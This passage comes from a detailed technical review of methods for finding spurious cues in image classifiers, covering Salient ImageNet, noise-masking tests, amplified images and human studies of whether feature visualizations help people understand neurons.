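| Mislabeled | 257 | 144 | 401 |
| Error rate | 41.8% | 21.0% | 30.9% |
| Share of all errors | 64% | 36% | 100% |

The network therefore mislabels purses with a weak buckle response about twice as often as the others. The published increase of 10.9 points understates this difference because it is measured against an average that includes the weak-response purses. The program chose the neuron and the threshold on the same photographs it used to measure the error rates, which exaggerates the difference somewhat, but a gap of 21 points among 1,300 photographs is much too large to come from that alone.

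Singla and colleagues call the buckle overemphasized rather than spurious because it is part of a purse. They mean that the network does too badly when the buckle is missing. Other rules involve the surroundings. The error rate for monasteries rises from 38.6% to 63.5% when the greenery neuron responds weakly, and the error rate for maillots rises from 65.9% to 75.6% when the water neuron responds strongly. Among photographs that the network labels "Rhodesian ridgeback", a weak response from the dog-collar neuron raises the error rate from 20.9% to 31.8%.

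Singla and colleagues suggest adding training images of monasteries and maillots against more varied backgrounds and of ridgebacks without collars, and masking the buckles on purses. Engineers who tried Barlow also most often proposed collecting data. Nobody tested whether these remedies work.

The tree uses only activations, so the attack images don't affect it. They help an engineer name what the neuron responds to, and the engineer chooses a fix based on that name. If neuron 1456 responded to shiny metal in general rather than buckles, the error rates would be the same, but masking buckles would leave other shiny metal, such as zippers and chains, in the images.

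Barlow also depends on the network making errors. If the network labels every photograph of a class correctly because of the background, the tree cannot identify the background as a misleading cue.

### Starting from the class score

Singla and Feizi avoid this limitation by ranking neurons without reference to errors. They take all the training photographs that the robust network assigns to class i, average neuron j's activation over them, and multiply by the weight:

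importance of neuron j for class i = wᵢⱼ × (average of aⱼ)

The class score is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant bᵢ, so the importances of all 2,048 neurons and bᵢ add up to the average score for the class. Each neuron's importance is its contribution to that average. Singla and Feizi examined the five most important neurons for each class.

Five neurons per class may be too few. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) restricted a robust ResNet-50 to the ten neurons with the largest weights for each class, and its accuracy fell from 61.2% to 29.0%. They ranked neurons by weight alone, so the result doesn't apply exactly here, but it suggests that a typical class score depends on many more than five neurons. Singla and Feizi also found more spurious cues at ranks four and five than at higher ranks, and they recommend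 inspecting neurons further down the ranking.

The study covered 232 classes, mostly ones on which a standard or a robust ResNet-50 did especially well or badly, which gave 1,160 pairs of a class and a neuron. Five Mechanical Turk workers judged each pair. They saw the class's name, its definition and three example photographs, alongside the usual three kinds of picture of the neuron, and said whether the neuron's visual attribute was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. A pair counted as spurious if at least three workers chose a separate object or the background.

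The wording of the task affected workers' answers. In a trial, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers then called a dog's limbs spurious, since people can still recognize a dog when its limbs are hidden. In the final version, the researchers asked only whether the attribute is part of the object.

Of the 1,160 pairs, 160 were found to be spurious, across 93 classes. Space bars, miniskirts and seat belts each had five spurious neurons out of five. Some neurons are spurious for several classes, such as neuron 925 for black swans, American coots, drakes and hippopotamuses, so it presumably responds to water.

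Singla, Moayeri and Feizi repeated the procedure for the other 768 classes and found 468 spurious pairs among 3,840. This brought the total for ImageNet to 630 of 5,000 pairs, about one in eight, spread over 357 classes. The mountain neuron counts as spurious for skis and marmots but as core for valleys and volcanoes. Deleting the neuron therefore wouldn't fix the network, because the volcano score depends on it, and only the neuron's weights for particular classes are questionable.

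The figure of 630 is a count of judgments about the leading neurons of one robust network, not of cues that cause errors. Some spurious cues help the network classify images correctly. In one photograph, most of a matchstick lies outside the frame, and the network labels it correctly because of the flame. In another, the network labels a fireboat as an airship because of what looks like a cloudy sky.

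Singla, Moayeri and Feizi compared the photographs that the robust network wrongly assigned to a class with those it assigned correctly. In 101 classes, one of the two groups activated the spurious neurons more and the core neurons less. In 84 of these classes it was the wrongly assigned group, which suggests that the spurious cues caused the errors. In the other 17 the pattern was reversed, so the spurious neurons were better indicators of a correct assignment than the core neurons.

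### Adding noise to the marked region

The workers' judgments don't show whether a standard network uses these cues. To test this, Singla and Feizi added noise to the region that a neuron's heatmap marks and measured how much accuracy a standard ResNet-50 lost. The altered photograph is

x′ = x + σ M z

where M is the neuron's activation map and z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, drawn separately for each pixel value. With σ = 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of a quarter of the range from black to white where the map is 1, and there is no noise where the map is 0. They preferred noise to blacking out the region because the network had never seen black patches in training, so a loss of accuracy might have reflected the strange patch instead of the missing cue.

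Each pair of class and neuron was tested on the 65 photographs of the class that activate the neuron most. Adding noise to the fingers in photographs of band aids lowered the network's accuracy by 41.5 percentage points, or 27 of the 65 photographs. Accuracy fell by 46.2 points for space bars when the noise was on the neighboring keys, and by 32.3 points for plates when it was on the food.

The class "drake", a male duck, shows how such results compare with those for core neurons. The network correctly labels 95% of the training photographs in this class. At σ = 0.25, noise in the regions of the two spurious neurons is far more damaging than noise in the regions of the three core neurons, such as the bird's head. However, the spurious neurons' maps also add more noise in total, so Singla and Feizi raised σ for the core neurons until the noise was about as large. The table gives the size of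 the noise as its average Euclidean length.

| Neuron | Workers' judgment | Noise length at σ = 0.25 | Points lost | Noise length at higher σ | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 925 | spurious | 47.5 | 41.5 | – | – |
| 341 | spurious | 55.2 | 46.2 | – | – |
| 1113 | core | 36.6 | 1.5 | 60.4 | 16.9 |
| 1339 | core | 32.9 | 4.6 | 54.7 | 16.9 |
| 736 | core | 28.9 | 0.0 | 55.6 | 7.7 |

The adjustment narrows the gap for drakes but doesn't close it. Singla and Feizi report similar trends in the 15 classes for which they give details, but their figures are more mixed. The spurious region still matters more in 11 classes, the two losses are nearly equal for bulbuls, and the core region matters more for house finches, coucals and jacamars. For house finches, noise on the core region causes a loss of 60.0 points, compared with 24.6 for equally large noise on the spurious region. These 15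 classes are also favorable examples, because they come from a group of 34 that had shown a large gap at σ = 0.25.

The standard ResNet-50 played no part in choosing the neurons, yet it often fails when noise covers the regions they mark. For classes such as band aid, the test therefore provides evidence that the workers couldn't, because it concerns the standard network directly and not just its robust stand-in.

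The noise test gives evidence that a region matters to the network, but doesn't identify which cue in that region matters. Fingers usually hold or wear the band aid, and the heatmap is coarse, so some of the noise probably lands on the band aid itself. The test also can't distinguish fingers from skin color, because the noise covers both. It doesn't show that the network would label fingers without a band aid as "band aid". Noise can also confuse a network by adding a misleading texture, even if the network made little use of what the noise covered.

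Singla, Moayeri and Feizi found related flaws when they extended the dataset. Spurious maps often covered much of the object, and the comparison of core and spurious regions used different photographs for each. They revised the test by merging a photograph's core maps into one, enlarging the result so that it covers more of the object, and treating everything else as the surroundings. They then measured accuracy on the same photographs with noise around the object (A₁) and with noise on it (A₂). Their score for reliance on the object is

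(A₁ − A₂) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā)), where ā = (A₁ + A₂)/2

The denominator is the largest possible gap between two accuracies with that average. Without it, a network that hardly reacts to noise anywhere would seem to treat the object and the surroundings alike. For a standard ResNet-50, A₁ is 84.5% and A₂ is 57.6%. Their average is 71.0%, so the largest possible gap is 57.9 points, and the actual gap of 26.9 points gives a score of 0.46. Across the 42 networks tested, convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23, so transformers seem to rely more on the surroundings.

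In the revised test, the ResNet-50 loses 34.6 points of accuracy from noise on the object and only 7.8 from noise around it. Singla and Feizi had found that four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise in spurious regions as in core regions, and concluded that the networks don't distinguish between them. The two tests use different classes and photographs, but the earlier result was probably due in part to spurious maps that spilled onto the object. The revised test treats all the surroundings as one region, though, so it can't show whether the network depends on the fingers or on something else.

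### What the attack images contributed

Salient ImageNet used attack images only when workers judged whether an attribute belongs to the object. The noise test used only activation maps. So did the check in which workers confirmed that, for 152 of 160 spurious neurons, the heatmaps stay on the same attribute in further photographs.

The larger check by Singla, Moayeri and Feizi also used heatmaps without attack images. It used the 260 photographs of a class that most activate the neuron, and confirmed 96.5% of core pairs but only 86.8% of spurious ones. The spurious figure is likely lower because photographs further down the ranking may lack the spurious cue. A duck, for example, nearly always has a head but is not always on water. The loss of 41.5 points for band aids doesn't support attack images in particular, because Singla and Feizi would have measured the same loss without them if they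 had chosen the same neuron.

It is unclear how much the attack images affected the workers' judgments. Singla and Feizi searched the workers' reasons and found more than 1,200 uses of "highlighted", the study's word for the heatmaps, and 29 of "amplified", its word for the attack images. The workers evidently relied mainly on the heatmaps, but they were instructed to do so unless the heatmaps were unclear. An attack image could also have influenced a worker who wrote about the heatmap's red region.

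The question also favored heatmaps, since it was mostly about where the attribute is. An attack image is more likely to change the answer when the red region covers both the object and something else, as with the cougar behind wires. Singla and Feizi didn't have a second group of workers label the same features using only the photographs and heatmaps, so there is no way to tell how many of the 160 spurious judgments depended on the attack images.

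### Photographs from two classes

Wong and colleagues looked for spurious cues by showing workers photographs without heatmaps or amplified images. They first replaced the last layer of a trained network with a sparse one, in which each class depends on only 20 to 30 neurons. This lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 74.0% to 72.2%. They then showed workers photographs from two classes that strongly activated the same neuron. The workers described any pattern the photographs shared and said whether it belonged to each object or to its surroundings.

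Like an attack image, a second class can partly narrow down which feature activates the neuron. Photographs of marmots have fur, whiskers and mountains in common, but they share little except mountains with photographs of skis. Singla and Feizi object that photographs from two classes can still share several features, and that this setup doesn't show which region is relevant. The sky, water and ground example illustrates their objection, since many classes of outdoor photographs contain all three.

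Wong and colleagues also tested some of the cues by hand-editing photographs. Adding a chain-link fence made the network with the sparse layer predict "ballplayer", and adding water made it predict "snorkel". In some cases the original network changed its prediction too. These edits are better evidence that the cue itself matters than noise is, although they show only a few examples. They used amplified images elsewhere, including in a study in which workers looked for the patterns behind misclassifications.

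### Images grown from gray

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) gave amplified images a larger role in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They looked for harmful cues, defined as cues that produce the label even when the object is absent. They amplified combinations of neurons in a robust ResNet-50 rather than single neurons. For each class, they multiplied the activations by the class weights and used principal component analysis to find the combinations that vary most among the class's training photographs.

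Ranking by variation can reveal cues that ranking by average misses. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 2 in the 15% of hummingbird photographs that show a bird feeder and zero in the rest, and another has an activation of 0.5 in every photograph. With equal weights, the averages are 0.3 and 0.5, so the ranking in Salient ImageNet puts the feeder neuron lower. Ranking by variation puts it higher, because the other neuron's activation is the same in every photograph.

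They started the optimization from uniform gray and used a radius of 30, which allows a change of about 20 levels out of 255 if spread evenly. They object that a feature attack on a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder may only strengthen what is already there. If optimization from gray produces a feeder without a bird, and the network confidently labels the image "hummingbird", the feeder alone may be enough for the label. An attack on a photograph with both can't show this, although it is still better for cases like the cougar behind wires.

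A machine learning researcher inspected ten combinations for each class, which took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A combination counted as spurious only if something other than the object dominated its amplified image, the five most activating photographs showed the same thing, and the heatmaps fell mainly outside the object. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious cues in 233 classes remained. Every cue therefore had to meet a condition on its amplified image, whereas Salient ImageNet used amplified images only to help with unclear cases.

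For their main test, Neuhaus and colleagues searched nine million real photographs for ones that show the cue without the object. They found bird feeders that four classifiers, three of them standard, all labeled "hummingbird". They also found graffiti labeled "freight car" and plants labeled "koala". This test provides stronger evidence than the noise test because it needs no masks and adds nothing artificial. It also shows that cues found in a robust network can mislead standard ones.

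They then collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 cues and measured how well a network separates them from test photographs of the class. The score is the probability that the network gives a random test photograph a higher class probability than a random photograph with only the cue, so a network that ignores the cue should score close to 1. The robust network averaged 0.630 and a standard ResNet-101 averaged 0.748, while the best networks trained on larger datasets exceeded 0.9. Each photograph had to fool at least two of four classifiers, one of which was the robust network, and this partly explains that network's low score. But the robust ResNet-50 from Salient ImageNet, which was not one of the four, also scored only 0.651.

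Salient ImageNet lists no spurious cue for 46 of these 100 classes. Some of these omissions are oversights, but not all, because the two methods use different criteria. The hummingbird, freight car and koala cues also mislead the robust network that Singla and Feizi used, but looking at its top five neurons did not reveal them.

Neuhaus and colleagues also removed each spurious combination's positive contribution from the class score. This raised the robust network's average from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points. For standard networks, they looked for the combination of neurons that most closely follows the robust network's combination across the photographs of a class. Removing its contribution raised the ResNet-101's average from 0.748 to 0.795 without reducing its accuracy. Most other standard networks gained less, so the networks match only partially.

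### Newer methods

Several newer methods replace the human inspector, which removes much of the need for amplified images. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) argues that the human inspection used in earlier work is too slow for large numbers of concepts. Its method maps how the concepts inside a vision transformer influence each other and picks out spurious ones automatically. To audit models that match images with text, *SPELUNKA* (2026) has other models caption photographs and propose associations in words. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) combines explanations of individual predictions with a large vision-language model to find and correct shortcuts.

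Other methods still depend on people but use ordinary photographs. *BlueGlass* (2025) examines directions from a sparse autoencoder in an object detector and names each one from the 64 examples that activate it most. One direction responds strongly to hands, so the detector may use hands as a shortcut. As with any set of top photographs, the examples don't show which property of the hands the direction responds to.

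*UNBOX* (2026) still uses generated images, but it is designed for classifiers whose training data and internal activations are unavailable, so it cannot attack single neurons. It searches for images that the classifier labels with high confidence, and people read these together with heatmaps and a list of descriptive words. For "baseball player", the results mostly reflect outdoor sports in general, which fits the classifier's tendency to confuse the class with soccer.

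Some of the automatic methods have so far mainly rediscovered known cues. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tests its method on seven ImageNet classes with previously reported spurious cues. The method finds the cues, and switching off the corresponding features reduces the network's reliance on them with little loss of accuracy. The examples in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* are freight cars and hummingbirds, two of the classes for which Neuhaus and colleagues had already found spurious cues using amplified images.

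## Whether the images help people understand neurons

The workers who labeled cues for Salient ImageNet wrote mostly about the heatmaps, so we can tell little from their answers about whether they learned anything from the attack images. In more direct studies, people either said which pictures they found helpful or predicted which new photographs would activate a neuron. These two measures can give different results, because a picture can make someone confident in a wrong interpretation.

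### What workers and engineers found helpful

Singla and colleagues tested Barlow's pictures on Mechanical Turk. They chose classes on which the robust ResNet-50 made a high, moderate or low number of errors and took, for each class, the ten neurons most informative about those errors. This gave 1,200 visualizations, each with photographs, heatmaps and feature attacks. Nearly every visualization was described by five workers, and 312 workers gave 5,971 answers in total.

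When asked which pictures were the most useful, workers chose the heatmaps in 43.18% of answers, the feature attacks in 17.67%, both in 32.14% and neither in 7%. Counting the "both" answers, they chose the heatmaps about 75% of the time and the attacks about 50%. "Neither" won the vote for only 11 of the 1,200 visualizations.

The heatmaps were clearly more popular, but the attacks seem to have given many workers something the heatmaps didn't. Singla and colleagues show four neurons for which the attacks got the most votes, from the classes goldfinch, Afghan hound, monarch butterfly and zebra. Most of these animals have a striking coat or pattern, and a heatmap that covers the animal doesn't show which of its properties matters. But four selected examples can't establish that this is why workers preferred the attacks.

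The survey had no comparison group. All workers saw all three kinds of picture, and "the photographs alone" was not an answer they could choose. Some workers may have understood the neuron from the photographs and then chosen whichever of the other pictures matched their idea.

Workers also wrote two descriptions, one of at most three words and one of at most 15. To measure agreement, Singla and colleagues represented each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, averaged the lists for each description, and computed the cosine similarity between descriptions of the same neuron. This similarity is 1 when two averages point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, so it can be high even if one worker writes "digit" and another writes "number".

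Agreement was higher for the longer descriptions, and reached 0.45 or more mainly when the pictures contained a few prominent objects. It is hard to tell whether 0.45 is high without knowing how similar the descriptions of two different neurons would be. Longer descriptions may be more similar because they contain more common words.

The published examples suggest that people can find a neuron easy to describe without agreeing on the description. Singla and colleagues list five neurons that workers found easy to describe and five that they found difficult. The average similarity of the longer descriptions is 0.42 in both groups. For one of the easy neurons, from the class "scuba diver", the short descriptions include "tube or human", "monkey-like" and "square face", and their similarity is 0.0. Some descriptions of other neurons, such as "psychedelic colors", seem to refer to by-products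 of the optimization.

Singla and colleagues also interviewed 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft for an hour each. Each practitioner inspected two groups of photographs, along with a small decision tree and pictures of the neurons it used. The first group was one of five that Singla and colleagues had selected because crowd workers found their main neurons easy to describe. The second was chosen at random. All 14 practitioners could describe the neurons for at least one group, and ten could for both.

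The four participants who failed on one group gave two reasons. Some neurons seemed to stand for more than one thing, such as sky and wires, and it was sometimes unclear how a change in activation would look in a picture. They asked for more than five example photographs, not for stronger amplification.

Several practitioners had specific suspicions. One thought a neuron used for seat belts was detecting hair. Another thought the network recognized water jugs only in professional photographs or against clean backgrounds. These ideas are worth following up, but the study did not check whether they were correct, and it had no group working without the attack images for comparison.

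### Predicting which photograph activates a neuron

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) had people make predictions about neurons in the intermediate layers of GoogLeNet. Predictions, unlike descriptions, can be scored as right or wrong. Participants saw nine reference images that activate a neuron strongly, nine that activate it least, and two new photographs, one of which activated the neuron strongly and the other hardly at all. They had to pick the photograph that activated it strongly. Someone guessing would be right 50% of the time.

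The reference images were either photographs or images optimized with the method of Olah and colleagues, which starts from noise and uses regularization. The table shows the share of correct answers in two experiments, one with 10 participants and one with 23.

| Reference images | Optimized images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
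| Only the strongest one, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

The optimized images helped, since people performed close to chance without reference images. But photographs helped more in every comparison, and people who saw them were more confident and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Choosing neurons whose optimized images looked especially clear made little difference.

Singla and colleagues suggest that engineers would benefit more from the images than crowd workers, who rarely see any like them. That may be true for debugging, but Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference in this task between laypeople and people who knew about neural networks. Participants also disagreed about how intuitive the optimized images were, and a few found them exhausting to interpret.

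One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the question is also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how a network responds to natural pictures, so this is the right test. I think the problem is instead that the task can be too easy to show what someone has understood.

Suppose a neuron responds to dog snouts, all nine reference photographs show dogs, and the two new photographs show a dog and a truck. Anyone can pick the dog without knowing whether the neuron responds to snouts, ears or fur. The task therefore hardly tests whether feature attacks separate features that occur together, which is their main purpose.

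Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, showed that people can also succeed by elimination. If the weakly activating photographs all show corn, for example, a person can rule out the new photograph with corn in it. The researchers kept the weakly activating photographs but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Some of the accuracy in such experiments therefore comes from elimination rather than from understanding what activates the neuron.

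### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet neuron, made two copies, and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each with a uniform color. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the neuron more.

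Each of five groups of 50 crowd workers saw a different kind of reference image:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Optimized images | 67% |
| Photographs, photographs mixed with optimized images, or partly blurred photographs | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60% |

All the reference images helped a little, and none clearly more than the others. Simple rules that ignore the neuron did almost as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered scores about 63%, as does choosing the one whose square covers the less varied region. Two of the researchers did the task themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the workers, so the workers' carelessness is unlikely to explain their low scores.

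Two of the groups are relevant to Barlow's layout. One saw five photographs and four optimized images together, and did no better than the groups that saw only one kind. The other saw photographs blurred except for the most important patch, which gives much the same information as a heatmap. The blurring didn't help either, even though the task is about location.

The result counts against the idea that optimized images show what causes a neuron to respond, but it is weaker evidence about feature attacks. A square that covers a tomato hides its color, shape and texture together, so learning from an attack image that the neuron responds to red and not to roundness doesn't help someone in this test. A better test of feature attacks would change the tomato's color in one copy of the image and its outline in the other.

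### A robust network among nine

Both of these experiments used a standard network, although feature attacks rely on robust ones. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task with two new photographs for nine networks, including a robust ResNet-50. They tested 84 randomly chosen neurons per network, and 30 people gave answers for each neuron.

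Optimized images helped people substantially more with the robust ResNet-50 than with the standard one. Every other network tested with such images did significantly worse than the robust ResNet-50, except GoogLeNet, for which researchers had originally tuned the method. This supports the claim that adversarial training makes optimized images easier to understand, using people's predictions instead of researchers' impressions. Even for the robust network, photographs helped far more than optimized images.

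These images are closer to feature attacks than those in the earlier experiments, but they still started from noise. The neurons also came from many layers, while Barlow uses only the penultimate one.

Participants also rated their confidence. Confident answers were more often correct for almost all networks when participants saw photographs, but for two networks at most when they saw optimized images. People therefore seem to be poor at judging whether they have understood an optimized image, which is a reason for caution about surveys like Barlow's.

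Zimmermann and colleagues then ran a harder version of the task on neurons from the standard ResNet-50 and from a ResNet-50 trained on images with captions. They did not include the robust network. They replaced the most activating photographs with new ones from the 99th percentile of activations, so about 12,800 photographs in a collection of 1.28 million would activate the neuron more strongly. People's accuracy with optimized images fell almost to chance, and their accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. This matters for debugging because an engineer often wants to explain a misclassified photograph that activates a neuron only moderately.

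### An experiment with amplified photographs

*Feature Accentuation* comes closest to a prediction test of feature attacks because its method changes a real photograph to increase a neuron's activation, though it uses a standard network and adds restrictions. The experiment had one question for each of 50 neurons from an intermediate layer of InceptionV1.

For each neuron, the experimenters chose a target, a part of a photograph that activates the neuron strongly but whose representation in the network differs from that of the neuron's top example. They then edited the target to activate the neuron more strongly. Participants chose between two other image parts, only one of which activates the neuron. The network's representations of these two parts are about equally similar to its representation of the target. One group saw the edited target as an explanation, another saw the neuron's top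 example, and a third saw no explanation.

| Explanation | People | Correct answers | Published standard error | √(p(1 − p)/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified target | 98 | 58.4% | 4.98 | 4.98 |
| Top example | 97 | 55.9% | 5.04 | 5.04 |
| None | 98 | 50.3% | 5.05 | 5.05 |

The paper reports that amplification was better on average, with a p-value of .021. This doesn't fit the published standard errors, which imply that the difference between the first two groups has a standard error of √(4.98² + 5.04²), or about 7.1 points. The 2.5-point lead would then be only about a third of a standard error, which gives a p-value of about .7.

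A possible explanation is that the published figures are standard errors for a share p when n people answer one question each. The last column of the table gives these standard errors in percentage points, and they match the published figures exactly. But participants apparently answered all 50 questions, and an average over 50 answers varies much less than a single answer. If someone guesses every time, their score has a standard deviation of √(0.25/50), or about 7.1 points. The average score of 98 such people has a standard error of only 0.7 points, and the difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 1.0 points.

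On this basis, the lead of 2.5 points is about 2.5 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about .01. If people's scores varied slightly more than guessing would produce, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, the p-value would be about .02. The published p-value is therefore plausible as a comparison of people's average scores, but the published standard errors are probably too large for those averages.

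Even so, such a p-value applies to other people answering the same 50 questions. It doesn't show that amplification would also give the best accuracy with 50 other neurons, which is what someone choosing a method wants to know. The counts for individual neurons are only weak evidence that it would. Accuracy was highest with amplification for 22 neurons, with the top example for 14, and without any explanation for 17, with ties presumably counted more than once. If the three conditions were equally good, each would be best for about 17 neurons.

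*Feature Accentuation* also used targets that differ from the top example, to test explanations of unusual responses. Explaining such responses is a reasonable use of the method, but choosing these targets puts the top example at a disadvantage. Participants also saw only one such example, whereas Borowski and colleagues found that nine photographs help much more than one. The experiment gives some support for amplifying the photograph in question, but the advantage is small and might disappear if participants saw more examples.

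### Tests with a planted cue

In an ordinary network, nobody knows for certain which cue causes a response, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation is right. Researchers can avoid this by planting a cue. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) does this with trojans, which are hidden faults that make a network give a particular wrong label whenever a trigger, such as a small sticker, appears in the image. A good method should reveal the trigger to someone who doesn't know about it.

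The benchmark contains 12 trojans of three types. Sixteen attribution methods, which produce heatmaps, struggled to highlight the trigger in an image, even with access to images that contained it. Seven existing methods for synthesizing images did better at revealing the triggers but still have much room for improvement, according to the paper, which also introduces two new methods.

This is the clearest result in favor of synthesized images over heatmaps. A heatmap can mark the sticker only if someone has a picture with the sticker in it, and an engineer looking for an unknown fault may not have one. An image synthesized from the network alone can in principle show the sticker.

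A feature attack starts from a photograph that already activates the neuron, so it makes less use of this advantage than an image grown from noise or gray. Trojans also differ from the cues that Barlow is used to find, because someone has deliberately linked the trigger to a label, whereas a network may use fingers as only one of many signs of a band aid. The benchmark concerns faults in a network's labels, so it doesn't show how well feature attacks reveal what single neurons respond to.

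### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies use better optimized images, but they don't settle whether people need them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which 174 participants predicted which of two images a network would favor. They were more likely to be right with images made by MACO than with those made by the method of Olah and colleagues. A control group saw no optimized images. Because the experiment compared ways of optimizing an image, it doesn't show whether MACO's images would also help more than photographs.

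In one task of Görgün and colleagues' study of VITAL, participants rated how well an optimized image of an inner-layer neuron reflects photographs that strongly activate the neuron. This tests whether the image resembles the photographs whose statistics VITAL copies. A participant could give a high rating without being able to predict anything about the neuron.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that people can't solve by elimination. In one, participants clicked where they expected a unit to activate in a new photograph. In the other, they described what activates the unit. The units were directions from sparse autoencoders in six vision transformers. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

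A click scores 0.5 if the response at that point equals the average for the photograph, and up to 1 if it is higher. The typical score ranged from 0.71 for DINOv2, a general-purpose network trained without labels, to 0.86 for a transformer of similar size trained to classify ImageNet. People did better when the responses were confined to small regions, which makes sense because a response spread over half the picture gives little indication of what triggered it.

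Participants were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, even though it had the lowest score for clicks and the least agreement between descriptions. As in the comparison of nine networks, confidence was a poor indicator of understanding. Colin and colleagues always showed a MACO image, nine photographs and nine heatmaps together, so it's unclear how much each kind of picture contributed. None of the six networks was adversarially trained.

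In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people described what two sparse autoencoder directions respond to, using five photographs marked with low, medium and high responses. One direction responded to bare tree branches and the other to bodies of water. The participants then predicted the responses to other images, which makes it possible to check whether a good description leads to good predictions. The test covered only two directions because even these took people 25 minutes on average, and it used marked photographs instead of optimized images.

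### Automated substitutes for human judges

The cost of such experiments is a reason to look for automated substitutes. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons would take more than 200,000 answers and about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop a measure that predicts people's accuracy. They first tried two measures themselves, how concentrated a neuron's response is within an image and how rarely the neuron responds, but neither reliably predicted how well people understood the neuron.

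According to Colin and colleagues, Zimmermann and others later replaced the participants with a measure of how similar two images look, and its scores correlated with people's results. But as with people in the dog and truck example, the measure could do well by matching whole pictures without identifying the relevant property.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) computes how clear a unit's example images are, how similar two units are, and whether a unit stands for several things. These measures agreed better with the judgments of recruited participants when computed with newer and stronger versions of CLIP. In the paper's tests, the measures often did better than the participants.

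Researchers can use such measures to find, among thousands of neurons, the ones with a confusing set of examples. The measures are less suited to deciding whether feature attacks help people. A model may recognize a buckle in a distorted image from details that a person would miss, or fail where a person would succeed. Zhou and colleagues and Görgün and colleagues used ratings by GPT-5.4 and recognition by CLIP, which have the same limitation.

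### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies had people predict the activations of the same neurons with and without feature attacks. Barlow's survey used feature attacks but didn't test predictions. The prediction experiments used images generated from noise or, in one case, photographs amplified by a different method in a standard network.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Two groups would see photographs and heatmaps for neurons in the penultimate layer of a robust ResNet-50, and one group would also see feature attacks. Both would then choose which of two new photographs activates the neuron more. The new photographs should separate properties that appear in the same place in the reference photographs. For a neuron that responds to tomatoes, a green apple and a red cushion would separate round shape from red color. A third group could see additional photographs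 instead of the attacks, to check whether the attacks help more than extra examples do.

The number of neurons matters as much as the number of people. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel treated a 10-point difference between two networks as practically relevant and calculated that they needed 86 neurons per network to detect it. Testing the same neurons in every group would require fewer, because differences in difficulty between neurons would largely cancel out. Detecting an advantage as small as the 2.5 points for accentuation would still require many more.

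## What an amplified image can wrongly suggest

Until someone runs that comparison, people who use feature attacks have to catch wrong readings themselves. The most common ones have known causes, and most are easy to check for.

### Patterns that were not in the photograph

An attack can insert a pattern that the photograph never contained. *Feature Accentuation* took a photograph of an iguana and amplified the classes whose scores it lowers most, including "school bus". The result has bus-like details, so a viewer could conclude that the network had found something bus-like in the iguana, when the original photograph lowers the score for that class.

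The opposite mistake is to conclude that the neuron ignores a picture because amplification hardly changes it, when the picture is already close to a maximum of the neuron's activation. This is probably rarer with feature attacks than with accentuation, which penalizes departures from the photograph. Without a penalty, optimization can usually raise the activation far above the level that photographs produce. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimized images for a model that predicts how strongly regions of the brain respond to what a person sees. For a region that responds to faces, the model predicted a response of 0.080 to a portrait photograph and 0.339 to an optimized image, about four times as high. This suggests that a photograph can be far from a maximum, although they tested only one photograph and their model isn't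 a classifier.

Printing the activation before and after the attack helps with both mistakes. The table uses invented numbers for a neuron whose activation typically rises to about 4 under attack.

| Activation before | Activation after | Change in the picture | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.0 | large | The attack inserted most of the pattern |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | moderate | The attack strengthened an existing pattern |
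| 3.9 | 4.0 | slight | The photograph already had the pattern |

Barlow and Salient ImageNet mostly avoid the problem in the first row by starting from photographs that activate the neuron strongly. The risk returns when an engineer attacks a misclassified photograph to diagnose the error. Even with a strongly activating photograph, the attack can add a second set of wires in an empty part of the sky. The opacity mask used in accentuation hides such additions, and a viewer can do much the same by ignoring changes outside the red regions of the original photograph's heatmap. The heatmap should use the same scale for all photographs.

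### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The practitioners who tried Barlow had trouble with a neuron that seemed to stand for both sky and wires. Another participant in the study by Singla and colleagues thought that the network used the same features for zebra patterns and spatulas. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Neither case is clearly polysemantic, because wires often have sky behind them and a slotted spatula has stripes. If feature attacks on images of a zebra and a spatula both produce stripes, the neuron probably has one meaning.

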